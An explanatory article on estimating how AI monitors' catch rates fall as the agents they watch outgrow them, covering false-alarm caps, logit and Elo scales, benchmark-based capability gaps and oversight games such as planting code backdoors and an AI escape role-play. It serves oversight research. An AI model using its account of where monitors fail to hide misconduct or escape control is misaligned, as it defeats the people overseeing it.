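# Measuring capability gaps and extrapolating how monitors degrade

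## What a degradation curve is and what it is used for

An AI monitor is a language model that reads another model's work and flags signs of misconduct. The monitored model, called the agent, writes code, runs experiments and moves files, leaving a transcript of what it did. Large AI companies already run monitors on their own agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors read the transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers examine whatever the monitors flag and decide how to respond. The monitor is usually less capable than the agent, because a smaller model costs less to run and a developer may have better reason to trust it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the ideal as having weaker but trusted monitors oversee stronger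 agents that may not be trustworthy.

Each time developers train a more capable agent, they must decide whether their current monitor is adequate or whether they need a stronger monitor or other safeguards. A company may know what share of its current agents' misconduct the monitor catches, but it cannot wait to see how the monitor performs on the new agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

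Monitoring is already expensive, so developers could save money by knowing how weak a monitor can be instead of always using the strongest available model. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system adds 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR aims to quantify "how much weaker (and thus cheaper) the monitor can safely be" than the model it watches (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February adds that such measurements can show which safeguards are necessary.

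A degradation curve uses data to relate a monitor's catch rate to the capability gap between the agent and the monitor. The catch rate is the share of the agent's successful misconduct that the monitor flags, and the capability gap is the agent's capability minus the monitor's on some stated scale. If the curve is sound, a developer can estimate the gap for a new agent and read off the expected catch rate.

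### Catch rates and false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 200 runs, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. In 100 of them, the misconduct runs, an agent did something forbidden and succeeded at it. In the other 100, the innocent runs, the agent only did its job. Without being told which are which, the monitor gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The tester then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every run that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.30, the monitor flags 80 of the misconduct runs and 5 of the innocent ones. Its catch rate is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of innocent runs that it wrongly flags, is 5%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.15, the monitor flags 92 of the misconduct runs and 20 of the innocent ones. The catch rate has risen by 12 points, although the monitor is no better at telling the two groups apart.

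A catch rate therefore means little without the false positive rate that came with it. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave monitors 14 runs in which an agent had tried to game its score and 35 in which it had honestly failed. With one prompt, a small monitor with eight billion parameters caught 4 of the 14 and raised no false alarms. With a second prompt, the same model caught 13 of the 14 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. A more capable monitor caught 9 of the 14 with one false alarm. Ranking the monitors by catch rate alone would put the small one with the second prompt first.

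The standard remedy is to fix the false positive rate in advance and let the threshold follow from it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, write this out formally. Let *s* be the suspicion score and α the highest tolerable false positive rate. The tester uses innocent runs to find a threshold q(α) such that

Pr(*s* > q(α) | innocent) ≤ α,

and the catch rate is then

Pr(*s* > q(α) | misconduct).

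The best monitor catches the largest share of misconduct while keeping its false alarm rate within the cap. The cap is there because human reviewers have limited time. A test set that is half misconduct doesn't show how much of that time false alarms would take up in ordinary use. If 10 out of 10,000 ordinary runs involve misconduct, the example monitor, at its 0.30 threshold, would catch about 8 of them and also send reviewers about 500 innocent runs.

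Studies choose different caps. Ben-Levi and colleagues report catch rates at 5%, as does METR in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), while *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) allows 10%. For the same monitor and runs, a looser cap can raise the catch rate but not lower it, so figures from these works belong on one curve only if they are recomputed at a common cap. The right cap also depends on the use. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sets its first screening layer to catch as much as it can and accepts some false alarms, because further layers examine what the first one flags.

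When the false positive rate is fixed, a point on a degradation curve is often much less precise than a single catch rate suggests, because the threshold is itself an estimate. In the 100-run example, the threshold depends on the few innocent runs with the highest scores. A different hundred runs would have given a different threshold, and so a different catch rate. A threshold that flags 5 of 100 innocent runs is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The count of 80 catches has its own sampling error, which gives a range of roughly 71% to 87%. METR had the same problem with 120 innocent runs, about 6 of which determined the threshold. When its analysts ignored the uncertainty in the threshold, their 95% intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When they included it, some intervals grew to about 50 points.

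### The logit scale

Catch rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line. The usual way round this is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A monitor with a catch rate of 80% catches four runs for every one it misses, so the odds are 4 and the logit is ln 4, or 1.39. The inverse, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts a logit *x* back to a catch rate *p*.

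| Catch rate | Caught for each one missed | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

Logits are symmetric around 50%, so a rate of 80% has a logit of 1.39 and a rate of 20% has a logit of −1.39. The scale has no upper or lower limit. It also stretches differences near 0% and 100%, which suits monitors because an improvement from 94% to 99% cuts misses from six in a hundred to one. That improvement adds 1.84 logits, while one from 50% to 55% adds 0.20.

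The choice of scale matters most for extrapolation. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misconduct by an agent of its own ability and 80% when the agent is one step ahead on some capability scale. A straight line through the percentages falls 15 points per step, so it predicts 65% at two steps, 50% at three and an impossible −10% at seven. A straight line through the logits falls 1.56 per step, so it predicts 46% at two steps and 15% at three. Both lines fit the two measurements exactly, but their predictions differ by 19 points just one step beyond the data.

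The logit line always stays between 0% and 100%, but it can still be wrong. At four steps it gives a catch rate of just under 4%. At a 5% false positive rate, a monitor that assigned scores at random would do better, because it would flag 5% of all runs, including those with misconduct. An agent could in principle push the catch rate below 5% if its misconduct looked less suspicious than innocent behavior usually does, but that would need to be shown with data. The logit is also infinite at exactly 0% and 100%, so a monitor that catches 14 out of 14 runs can't be placed on the scale unless the analyst works from the counts.

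There is a further reason to expect straight lines in logits, and it comes from the rating system that chess players use. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and give each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the party trying to get past oversight. The standard Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into the overseer's chance of winning:

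p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H its opponent's. Take the logit of both sides and the formula reduces to

logit(p) = 0.00576 × (E_G − E_H),

a straight line, on which every 100 points of rating are worth 0.58 logits. But the ratings in this formula measure role skill, meaning how good a model is at one particular job, and Engels and colleagues fitted them to the results of the contests themselves (they used four oversight games). General capability, which is what a public leaderboard or benchmark reports, need not produce the same straight line. Whether it does is something to test.

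### Reading the curve, and what shapes it

Picture the capability gap along the bottom of a graph, with zero where agent and monitor are equally capable and positive values where the agent is ahead. On the far left, where the monitor is much the stronger model, the catch rate sits near the top. It falls slowly at first as the gap grows, then steeply, and then levels off near the bottom. On the logit scale this curve becomes, in the simplest case, a falling straight line:

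logit(catch rate) = *a* − *b* × gap.

Here *a* sets the catch rate when the monitor and the agent are equally capable, and *b* sets how fast that rate falls as the gap grows. With *a* = 2.20 and *b* = 0.81, the monitor catches 90% of misconduct at a gap of zero, 80% at one step and 64% at two. A developer who requires a catch rate of at least 80% can solve the equation for the gap and conclude that the monitor may trail the agent by at most one step.

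METR has already found evidence for the general direction. It had agents try to complete a second task without a monitor noticing, and models with longer time horizons did better both as agents and as monitors. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Among agents whose reasoning the monitors could not see, a higher ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's also went with a higher share of runs in which the agent completed the second task undetected. So a developer who upgrades the monitor and agent together may see little change, while one who keeps the old monitor moves further right along the curve with every new agent.

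What else the curve shows depends on the scale researchers use to measure the gap, the pairs of models they test, and how hard they get the test agent to try.

The scale matters because models are not equally good at everything. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents that could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at stealth and at modelling an adversary. Such an agent may be far ahead of its monitor on a scale built from software tasks, yet might hardly be ahead on one built from the ability to go unnoticed. Changing the scale leaves the catch rate the same but moves it along the horizontal axis, which changes the slope of the curve. The first step is therefore to decide how to measure the gap, whether by Elo ratings, benchmark scores or the computing power that went into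 each model.

The pairs matter because a curve has data only for the gaps that somebody has tested. If every agent in the study was at most two steps ahead of its monitor, the prediction for four steps comes entirely from the assumed shape of the line. The agent the developer cares about is nearly always further ahead than any tested so far. Models in a study also differ in more than capability. Kezendirane cautions that capability alone may not explain why the more capable of the two monitors described above did better, since they came from different companies. A new agent also differs from earlier ones in more than capability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a monitor's access to useful reasoning may be fragile under new training procedures or data. METR's monitors caught on average 80% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they could see its reasoning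 and 52% when they could not. A change in training that made the reasoning less informative could therefore lower the catch rate even if the measured gap stayed the same. Whether the trend extends to future models depends on the statistics and on how closely the next agent resembles earlier ones.

The misconduct in these tests is mostly staged. Today's models may seldom misbehave on their own in a controlled test, so developers need a red team of people and models to make the test agent misbehave as capably as it can. Getting a model to show its full ability, by prompting, training or better tools, is called elicitation. GovAI points out that a company can learn about its monitors from staged misconduct only if it resembles real misconduct. In METR's experiment it often didn't. The agents had no special preparation for the task, only a small minority of the data showed them using interesting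 strategies, and METR says that better elicitation might change its conclusions about the trends. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that even a perfect red team is limited by what today's agents are able to do, so the tests probably understate what a more capable schemer would attempt.

The elicitation shortfall is the gap between what an agent could have done in the test and what the red team got it to do. An agent that performs below its ability is usually easier to catch, so the measured catch rate comes out too high. If the shortfall is the same for every agent, the whole line may be too high but have about the right slope. If the shortfall is larger for the most capable agents, the decline will look gentler than it is, and a developer who extends the line will rely on an old monitor for too long.

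## Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

An Elo rating measures a player's strength, calculated from wins and losses against other rated players. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. Researchers also use it for language models because it requires only a record of which model won each head-to-head contest, not an exam with an answer key. Monitoring fits this format fairly well because the monitor either flags an agent's misconduct or misses it.

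### From win rates to ratings

Only the differences between ratings matter. The standard formula from the previous section turns the difference between a monitor's rating E_G and an agent's rating E_H into the monitor's chance *p* of winning. Its base of 10 and divisor of 400 are conventions from chess, and other values would just stretch or shrink the scale. When the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. When the monitor leads by 400 points, its odds are 10 to 1, a win rate of 91%. Turning the formula round gives the lead that corresponds to an observed win rate:

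E_G − E_H = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

A monitor that wins 70% of its contests has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The base-10 logarithm of 2.33 is 0.368, and 400 times that is 147 points.

| Win rate | Odds | Lead in Elo points | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 1.78 | 100 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 147 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 | 241 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 382 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 512 | 2.94 |
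| 99% | 99 | 798 | 4.60 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant factor: one logit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

In practice, testers run every monitor against every agent, record the win rates in a table, and work out the ratings from it. Suppose monitor A catches agent X 90% of the time and agent Y 70% of the time, while monitor B catches X 76% of the time. A's rating is then 382 points above X's and 147 above Y's, so Y's must be 235 points above X's. B's rating is 200 points above X's and therefore 35 below Y's, so by the formula, B should catch Y 45% of the time. If a test of B against Y gives 45%, four ratings can reproduce the table exactly. If it gives 60%, no set of ratings can, and the best fit spreads the error over all four cells.

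The usual way to find the best fit is maximum likelihood. A computer adjusts all the ratings together until the observed results are as probable as the formula can make them. With p̂ for the observed win rate of a monitor against an agent, and p for the rate that the ratings imply, it maximises the sum over all pairs of

p̂ ln p + (1 − p̂) ln(1 − p).

The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. The tester therefore has to fix one rating arbitrarily. Fourteen monitors and fourteen agents yield 196 win rates, which the fit reduces to 28 ratings, 27 of them free to vary. This reduction is justified only if differences between the ratings can closely reproduce the 196 win rates.

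### General ratings and role ratings

A developer planning for the next agent needs to know how role skill grows as general capability increases. Engels and colleagues measured this with 14 models, from a three-billion-parameter Llama model to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. Each model has two role ratings, as overseer and as adversary, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and pick the better of two anonymous answers. The general ratings range from 1103 to 1377.

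The researchers describe the relation between a role rating and the general rating *g* as a sloping line with a plateau at each end:

- role rating = E_low, if g ≤ g₁
- role rating = E_low + α(g − g₁), if g₁ < g < g₂
- role rating = E_high, if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a model cannot play the game at all, so a little more ability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above g₂, more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Between g₁ and g₂, each general point adds α role points. If α is 0.5, an agent that gains 100 general points gains 50 as an adversary, which lowers the overseer's log-odds of winning by 0.29.

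The overseer and the adversary each have their own α, and the difference between the two values can matter as much as their size. Suppose α is 1 for agents and 0.5 for monitors. If a developer replaces both with models that are 100 general points better, the agent gains 100 role points and the monitor gains only 50. A monitor that won 80% of the time before the change would then win 75%, even though the general gap is the same.

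To test the plateaus, Engels and colleagues chose a game simple enough to solve completely. Two players take turns counting upwards, each adding between 1 and 4, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win by adding five minus whatever the opponent just added. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers set the programs against each other. Ratings were low and flat among the weakest models, then rose roughly in a line, and levelled off among the strongest models once their programs played the winning strategy. This shows that the shape can occur, but the game has a known perfect strategy, and nobody knows whether monitoring has a similar ceiling or how far away it is.

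For the oversight games, the researchers let the data decide how many plateaus to include. They compared a plain line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau and the full shape, using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here *k* is the number of parameters in the fit and *L* is the probability of the data when those parameters take their best-fitting values. The preferred fit is the one with the lowest AIC. A plain line has two parameters and each plateau adds one, so a plateau has to raise ln L by more than 1 to lower the AIC. This helps avoid mistaking noise for a plateau, but it can't detect plateaus outside the range of the tested ratings. If the true line levels off at 1500 and the strongest model tested has a rating of 1377, the criterion will select the line without a plateau.

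### Four oversight games

Backdoor Code is the game closest to what an AI monitor does. The adversary plants a hidden fault in a working program, and the overseer reads the code and judges whether it contains one. The adversary wins only if the program still passes its original tests, the fault works and the overseer misses it. Adversaries' ratings in this game rose steeply with general rating, while overseers' ratings barely changed. But the overseers started so far ahead that even the strongest adversaries won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers.

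The adversaries' Elo line is steep mostly because more capable models produced working faults more often. An adversary that could not produce one in five attempts lost the game before the overseer had read anything. When Engels and colleagues looked only at the games with a working fault, more capable adversaries were no more likely to fool the overseer. A catch rate counts only misconduct that succeeded, so it would exclude the failed attempts, and a degradation curve drawn from the same games would be much flatter than the Elo line suggests. The scoring also doesn't penalize false alarms. An overseer that called every program suspicious would never lose, so the overseers' ratings partly reflect how readily each model raises an alarm.

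Mafia is a party game of hidden roles. One player is the Mafia and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseers. Each night the Mafia eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk in three rounds, then vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins when only one villager is left. Elo ratings rose roughly in a straight line with ability in both roles, but more steeply for the villagers, so added ability helped detection more than deception.

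In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The overseer is a judge who reads the exchange, without seeing the article or other source behind the question, and picks a side. The questions came from four data sets, 20 from each. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not. Results were similar on two of the other sets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance stayed mostly flat as capability increased, for both judges and debaters. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' performance to stay flat because a debate sets the two sides against each other. An ordinary monitor sees only the agent's side of the story in the transcript, with no opponent to challenge it.

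Wargames is a role-play in which an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitoring AI tries to contain it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the consequences of both players' plans and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Models with higher general ratings were better overseers. The paper describes the adversaries' ratings as mostly constant, whereas an earlier post by Engels and colleagues describes them as rising slowly. In the transcripts, models of all abilities tried roughly the same strategies, which may explain why the adversaries' ratings grew so little. The game tests planning an escape in a story, which is very different from carrying one out.

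| Game | Overseer's rating as general rating rises | Adversary's rating as general rating rises | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, more steeply | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | about flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | about flat | 9.4% |

The slopes differ so much between games that a slope measured in one can't be used to predict the slope in another. A developer who wants to know how well a code-reading monitor will work as the capability gap grows has to measure a code-reading task. Engels and colleagues also see reason for hope in this variation, because it suggests that oversight can be designed. They recommend setups in which overseers start with an advantage and gain a lot from added ability, while adversaries gain little.

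Sampling error also limits what the fitted lines can show. Each pair of models played 50 Wargames, so a single win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or roughly 100 Elo points. Pooling a model's games against all 13 models in Wargames narrows the margin to about 27 Elo points.

### The projections at 400 points

The projected success rates in the table are for an adversary 400 general Elo points above the overseer. At that gap, Chatbot Arena's visitors would prefer the stronger model's answer 91% of the time. The rates fall further at larger gaps and, according to Engels and colleagues, are close to zero beyond about 1,000 points.

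These rates are for nested oversight, not for one monitor catching one agent. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The projections use the number of steps that makes this product largest.

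A made-up game shows why there is a best number of steps. Suppose each Elo point of general ability adds one Elo point in either role, and an overseer beats an adversary of equal general ability 85% of the time, which is a 300-point advantage. Against an adversary 400 points stronger, the overseer is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. If one model is placed halfway between them, the adversary at each of the two steps is only 200 points stronger, so the overseer leads by 100 points and wins 64% of the time. Both steps succeed 41% of the time, compared with 36% for the direct attempt. With three steps, the success rate falls to 38%, because the easier contests no longer make up for the extra chance to fail.

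Because the options always include a chain of one step, a single overseer facing the full 400-point gap could do no better than the projected rate and might do worse. The published figures are therefore upper limits on how well a single monitor would do, provided the fitted lines continue.

It is doubtful that the lines continue. The weakest and strongest models in the study are 274 points apart, so at a gap of 400 at least one of the players lies outside the data. Small errors in a slope grow over that distance. If the adversary's α is 1.2 instead of 1.0, its rating is 80 points higher at the end of a 400-point extension, which lowers an oversight success rate of 20% to 14%. The projections also assume that neither line levels off. The true success rates would be higher if the adversaries' line did, and could be lower if the overseers' line did. The projection for Backdoor Code depends most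 obviously on this assumption. Overseers in the experiment won about half the games even against the strongest adversaries, and the projected 10% comes from extending the adversaries' steep line well beyond those models.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is the highest of the four, but it provides hardly any oversight because a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Since the debaters' line is flat, the result depends on how good the judge is and very little on the gap.

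Mafia also has a chance baseline. If the villagers ignored the discussion and drew lots among all the surviving players to decide whom to vote out, they would win 37.5% of games that open with a day and 47% of games that open with a night. The projected 13.5% is far below both. A very persuasive Mafia might make the villagers do worse than chance, but the projection is not evidence that this would happen, because the Elo formula, like any straight line in logits, can predict rates below chance.

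### What a public rating measures

The researchers took the study's general ratings from a leaderboard of human preferences, which they call an imperfect proxy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well the model performs long, consequential tasks. The misconduct that worries developers mostly happens in long tasks. A company could gain 50 points by making its model's answers friendlier and better laid out, without making the model any better at hiding a change in a code base or finding a hidden one. Engels and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the counting game, where some weaker models strayed from the expected curve.

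Companies can also influence the ratings through what they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The leaderboard fits its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same mathematical form as Elo and relies on the published results being an unbiased sample. Publishing only the best score biases that sample. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

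Part of such a rise can be luck. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if a company publishes only its top score, that score will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted several versions of models to the live site and found that this could bring an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

A hundred points is more than a third of the range of ratings available to Engels and colleagues. Eleven of their 14 models came from Google or Meta, two of the three companies that Singh and colleagues name as the main beneficiaries of private testing. This does not show that those ratings were inflated, but the published error margins, at most 8 points either way, would not reflect any inflation because they cover only the noise in the votes.

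Overrating an agent makes its monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of an agent's misconduct at a published gap of 300 points, but the agent's rating is 100 points too high. The monitor was actually tested at a gap of 200. If the next agent is rated accurately and the gap is 300, the developer will expect the monitor to catch 70% of its misconduct, but it will catch less. Overrating the monitor has the opposite effect.

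### One number for each model

Even if every vote were honest and every user an expert, a model's rating would still depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of games. With only these two in the pool, A is 70 points ahead. Then model C joins, which is evenly matched with A but loses to B 90% of the time. A maximum-likelihood fit to all three now puts B about 50 points ahead of A, although A still beats B 60% of the time and neither has changed. New models join a public leaderboard constantly, so the gap between a monitor and an agent can drift in this way after someone has used it to plot a curve. Ratings from separate pools can't be compared unless some models appear in both, because each pool has its own arbitrary zero.

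The same example shows the deeper difficulty, which is that some sets of results do not fit on a line. The extreme case is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, the three models have identical records and therefore identical ratings, and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. It is wrong by 30 points each time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worked out exactly when Elo can reproduce a table of win rates. In terms of three players, the condition is that

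logit(p_AB) + logit(p_BC) + logit(p_CA) = 0

for every trio, where p_AB is A's win rate against B. In the cycle above the sum is 3 × 1.39, or 4.16. They describe Elo as essentially an average taken in logits, and the average discards whatever is cyclic.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real-world games as typically having one part in which stronger players reliably beat weaker ones and another in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found such cycles in the results of human chess players, with the most among players of middling strength.

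Elo can also fail when there are no cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the two leads of 147 points add up to 294, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. If A actually beats C 95% of the time, the order of the three is still clear, but the ratings give the wrong odds. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes this distinction in its full title, which describes real-world games as transitive but not additive. Extending a line to a bigger gap assumes that the leads add up.

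In monitoring, each model acts as either monitor or agent, so A beating B and B beating C has no direct counterpart. The equivalent is a monitor that is better suited to one agent than to another. Suppose monitor M reads code well and monitor N reads correspondence well, while agent X hides its misconduct in code and agent Y hides it in messages. M catches 80% of X's misconduct and 50% of Y's, while N catches 50% of X's and 80% of Y's. The fitted ratings are equal for the two monitors and equal for the two agents, so they predict a 65% catch rate for all four pairs. The ratings don't help a developer choose a monitor for X, even though the catch rates show that M is better.

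Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which gives each player extra numbers alongside the rating to capture the cyclic part, so it can represent rock-paper-scissors. But it needs more data to fit, and a model described by three or five numbers has no single position on the horizontal axis of a degradation curve. A simpler option is to keep ordinary Elo and compare its predicted win rates with the observed ones for each pair. If the differences are no larger than sampling error would produce, one number per role is enough for those models. If M and N appear in the table, the tester can fit separate curves for code and for correspondence.

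### Rating models on the oversight task itself

Testers can avoid the leaderboard's faults by rating monitors and agents only on oversight contests, as Engels and colleagues did for their role ratings. Human preferences then don't affect the ratings, and a company gains nothing by submitting ten versions to a public site. To make the ratings agree with catch rates, the tester would count each piece of successful misconduct as one game, set every monitor's threshold to the same false positive rate, and count a win for the monitor if it flags the run. This would fix both problems with the scoring in Backdoor Code, which counts failed attempts and lets an overseer win by flagging everything.

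The drawback is that the rating no longer predicts the catch rate independently. The difference between a monitor's rating and an agent's is, by construction, the fitted logit of the catch rate multiplied by 174. A graph of one against the other is therefore a straight line for any set of models, so its straightness is not evidence about them. The ratings can still predict catch rates for pairs that nobody has tested. Once a new agent has faced two monitors, for example, the tester can use its rating to predict the catch rates for the other twelve, then check those predictions.

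Each new model also has to be tested against opponents before it has a rating. If a monitor catches about 80% of an agent's successful misconduct, a hundred such runs determine the agent's rating only to within about 85 points either way, even if the monitor's own rating is known exactly. A monitor that catches every run by every agent has no finite rating until it misses one. A monitor that scores runs at random would catch 5% of misconduct at a 5% false positive rate, which corresponds to a deficit of 512 points, so larger deficits have little meaning.

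Elo ratings depend on the contest as much as on the models. Changing the prompts, tools or hiding places creates a different game with its own ratings. A red team that worked harder would raise an agent's rating as an adversary, even if the model stayed the same.

The main limit on using Elo ratings for forecasting is that an agent still in training has played no games. A developer who wants to know its rating as an adversary in advance has to infer it from something already known, such as how quickly general capability has been rising. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a general rating as well as the two role ratings, so their projections depend on the leaderboard even though their role ratings do not. Their method would work just as well with a different general measure on the horizontal axis, preferably one based on the kind of work that agents do.

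## Measuring the gap with benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, such as mathematics problems with known answers or real software bugs to fix. A developer can run one on a new agent before testing it against any monitor, and the result doesn't depend on which answers the public prefers. Subtracting the monitor's score from the agent's gives a simple measure of the capability gap, but the same difference in scores can represent very different gaps in ability.

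### Why raw score differences mislead

A lead of five percentage points is a larger gap in logits near 100% than near 50%. An agent that scores 55% where its monitor scores 50% is ahead by 0.20 logits. If the scores are 95% and 90%, the agent is ahead by 0.75 logits, because it makes half as many errors as the monitor.

Converting scores to logits helps only where the benchmark can still tell models apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists models' raw scores beside their ratings on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both score 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, although they are six points apart on the index. GSM8K is saturated: capable models get nearly everything right, and the few remaining errors are a poor measure of ability. FrontierMath has the opposite problem, because its mathematics questions are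 too hard for most models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both score 0% on it, rounded to the nearest point, so it shows no gap between them, yet they score 4% and 32% on a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition.

Guessing distorts the bottom of the scale too. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives a score of about 25%. The usual correction is to subtract 25 points and divide by 0.75, so that 40% becomes 20% and 30% becomes about 7%. This widens the gap between two models with those scores from 0.44 logits to 1.25.

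A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, depending on the configuration. That is a range of 0.34 logits for the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real code, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) moved one model's score by up to 15 points. If a tester takes the monitor's score from one report and the agent's from another, a difference in testing software can look like a difference in capability.

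Even a carefully run benchmark measures accuracy only on its own questions. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). A capability gap is a claim about the broader population, which the benchmark only samples. A score of 80% on 200 questions therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way from random variation in the choice of questions alone.

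### One scale for models and benchmarks

Item response theory is a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It treats each score as the joint result of the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty, and estimates both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar model for AI:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

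Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the sigmoid function, the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that level. The slope is steep if the problems are all about equally hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard ones.

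When two models take the same benchmark, its difficulty cancels out:

C_agent − C_monitor = (logit of agent's score − logit of monitor's score) / α_b.

Logit differences on different benchmarks are therefore comparable only after the tester divides each one by its benchmark's slope.

The method can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them through shared benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 88% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 12% and model C scores 50% on a hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 2, B is one unit ahead of A and C is one unit ahead of B, so C is two units ahead of A. In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the observed ones as closely as possible.

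Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the fit needs enough overlap between benchmarks to connect them.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty does not change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope also leaves the products in the formula unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests common-sense language understanding.

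These choices don't affect what a degradation curve predicts. If the units are half as large, every gap is twice as many units and the catch rate falls half as much per unit. But a slope can't be interpreted without knowing its scale, and a tester should take the monitor's and the agent's capabilities from the same fit.

The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates of it are probably too high. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the sigmoid, where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the score. Suppose the best model scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is 1.9 units above that model's capability if the slope is 2, but only 1.0 unit above it if the slope is 4. We can't tell which slope is right from one low score. This matters for monitoring because a frontier agent may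 have saturated all but the hardest benchmarks, and its rating then depends heavily on them.

### What a gap of 0.88 means

Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. If GPT-4o monitored GPT-5, the capability gap would be 0.88 units. To make such numbers easier to interpret, they compared the capabilities with METR's time horizons for the same models and fitted a conversion:

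horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

This gives GPT-4o a horizon of about 7 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 181 minutes. The constant 4.58 cancels when one horizon is divided by the other, so the ratio depends only on the gap:

exp(3.69 × 0.88) ≈ 26.

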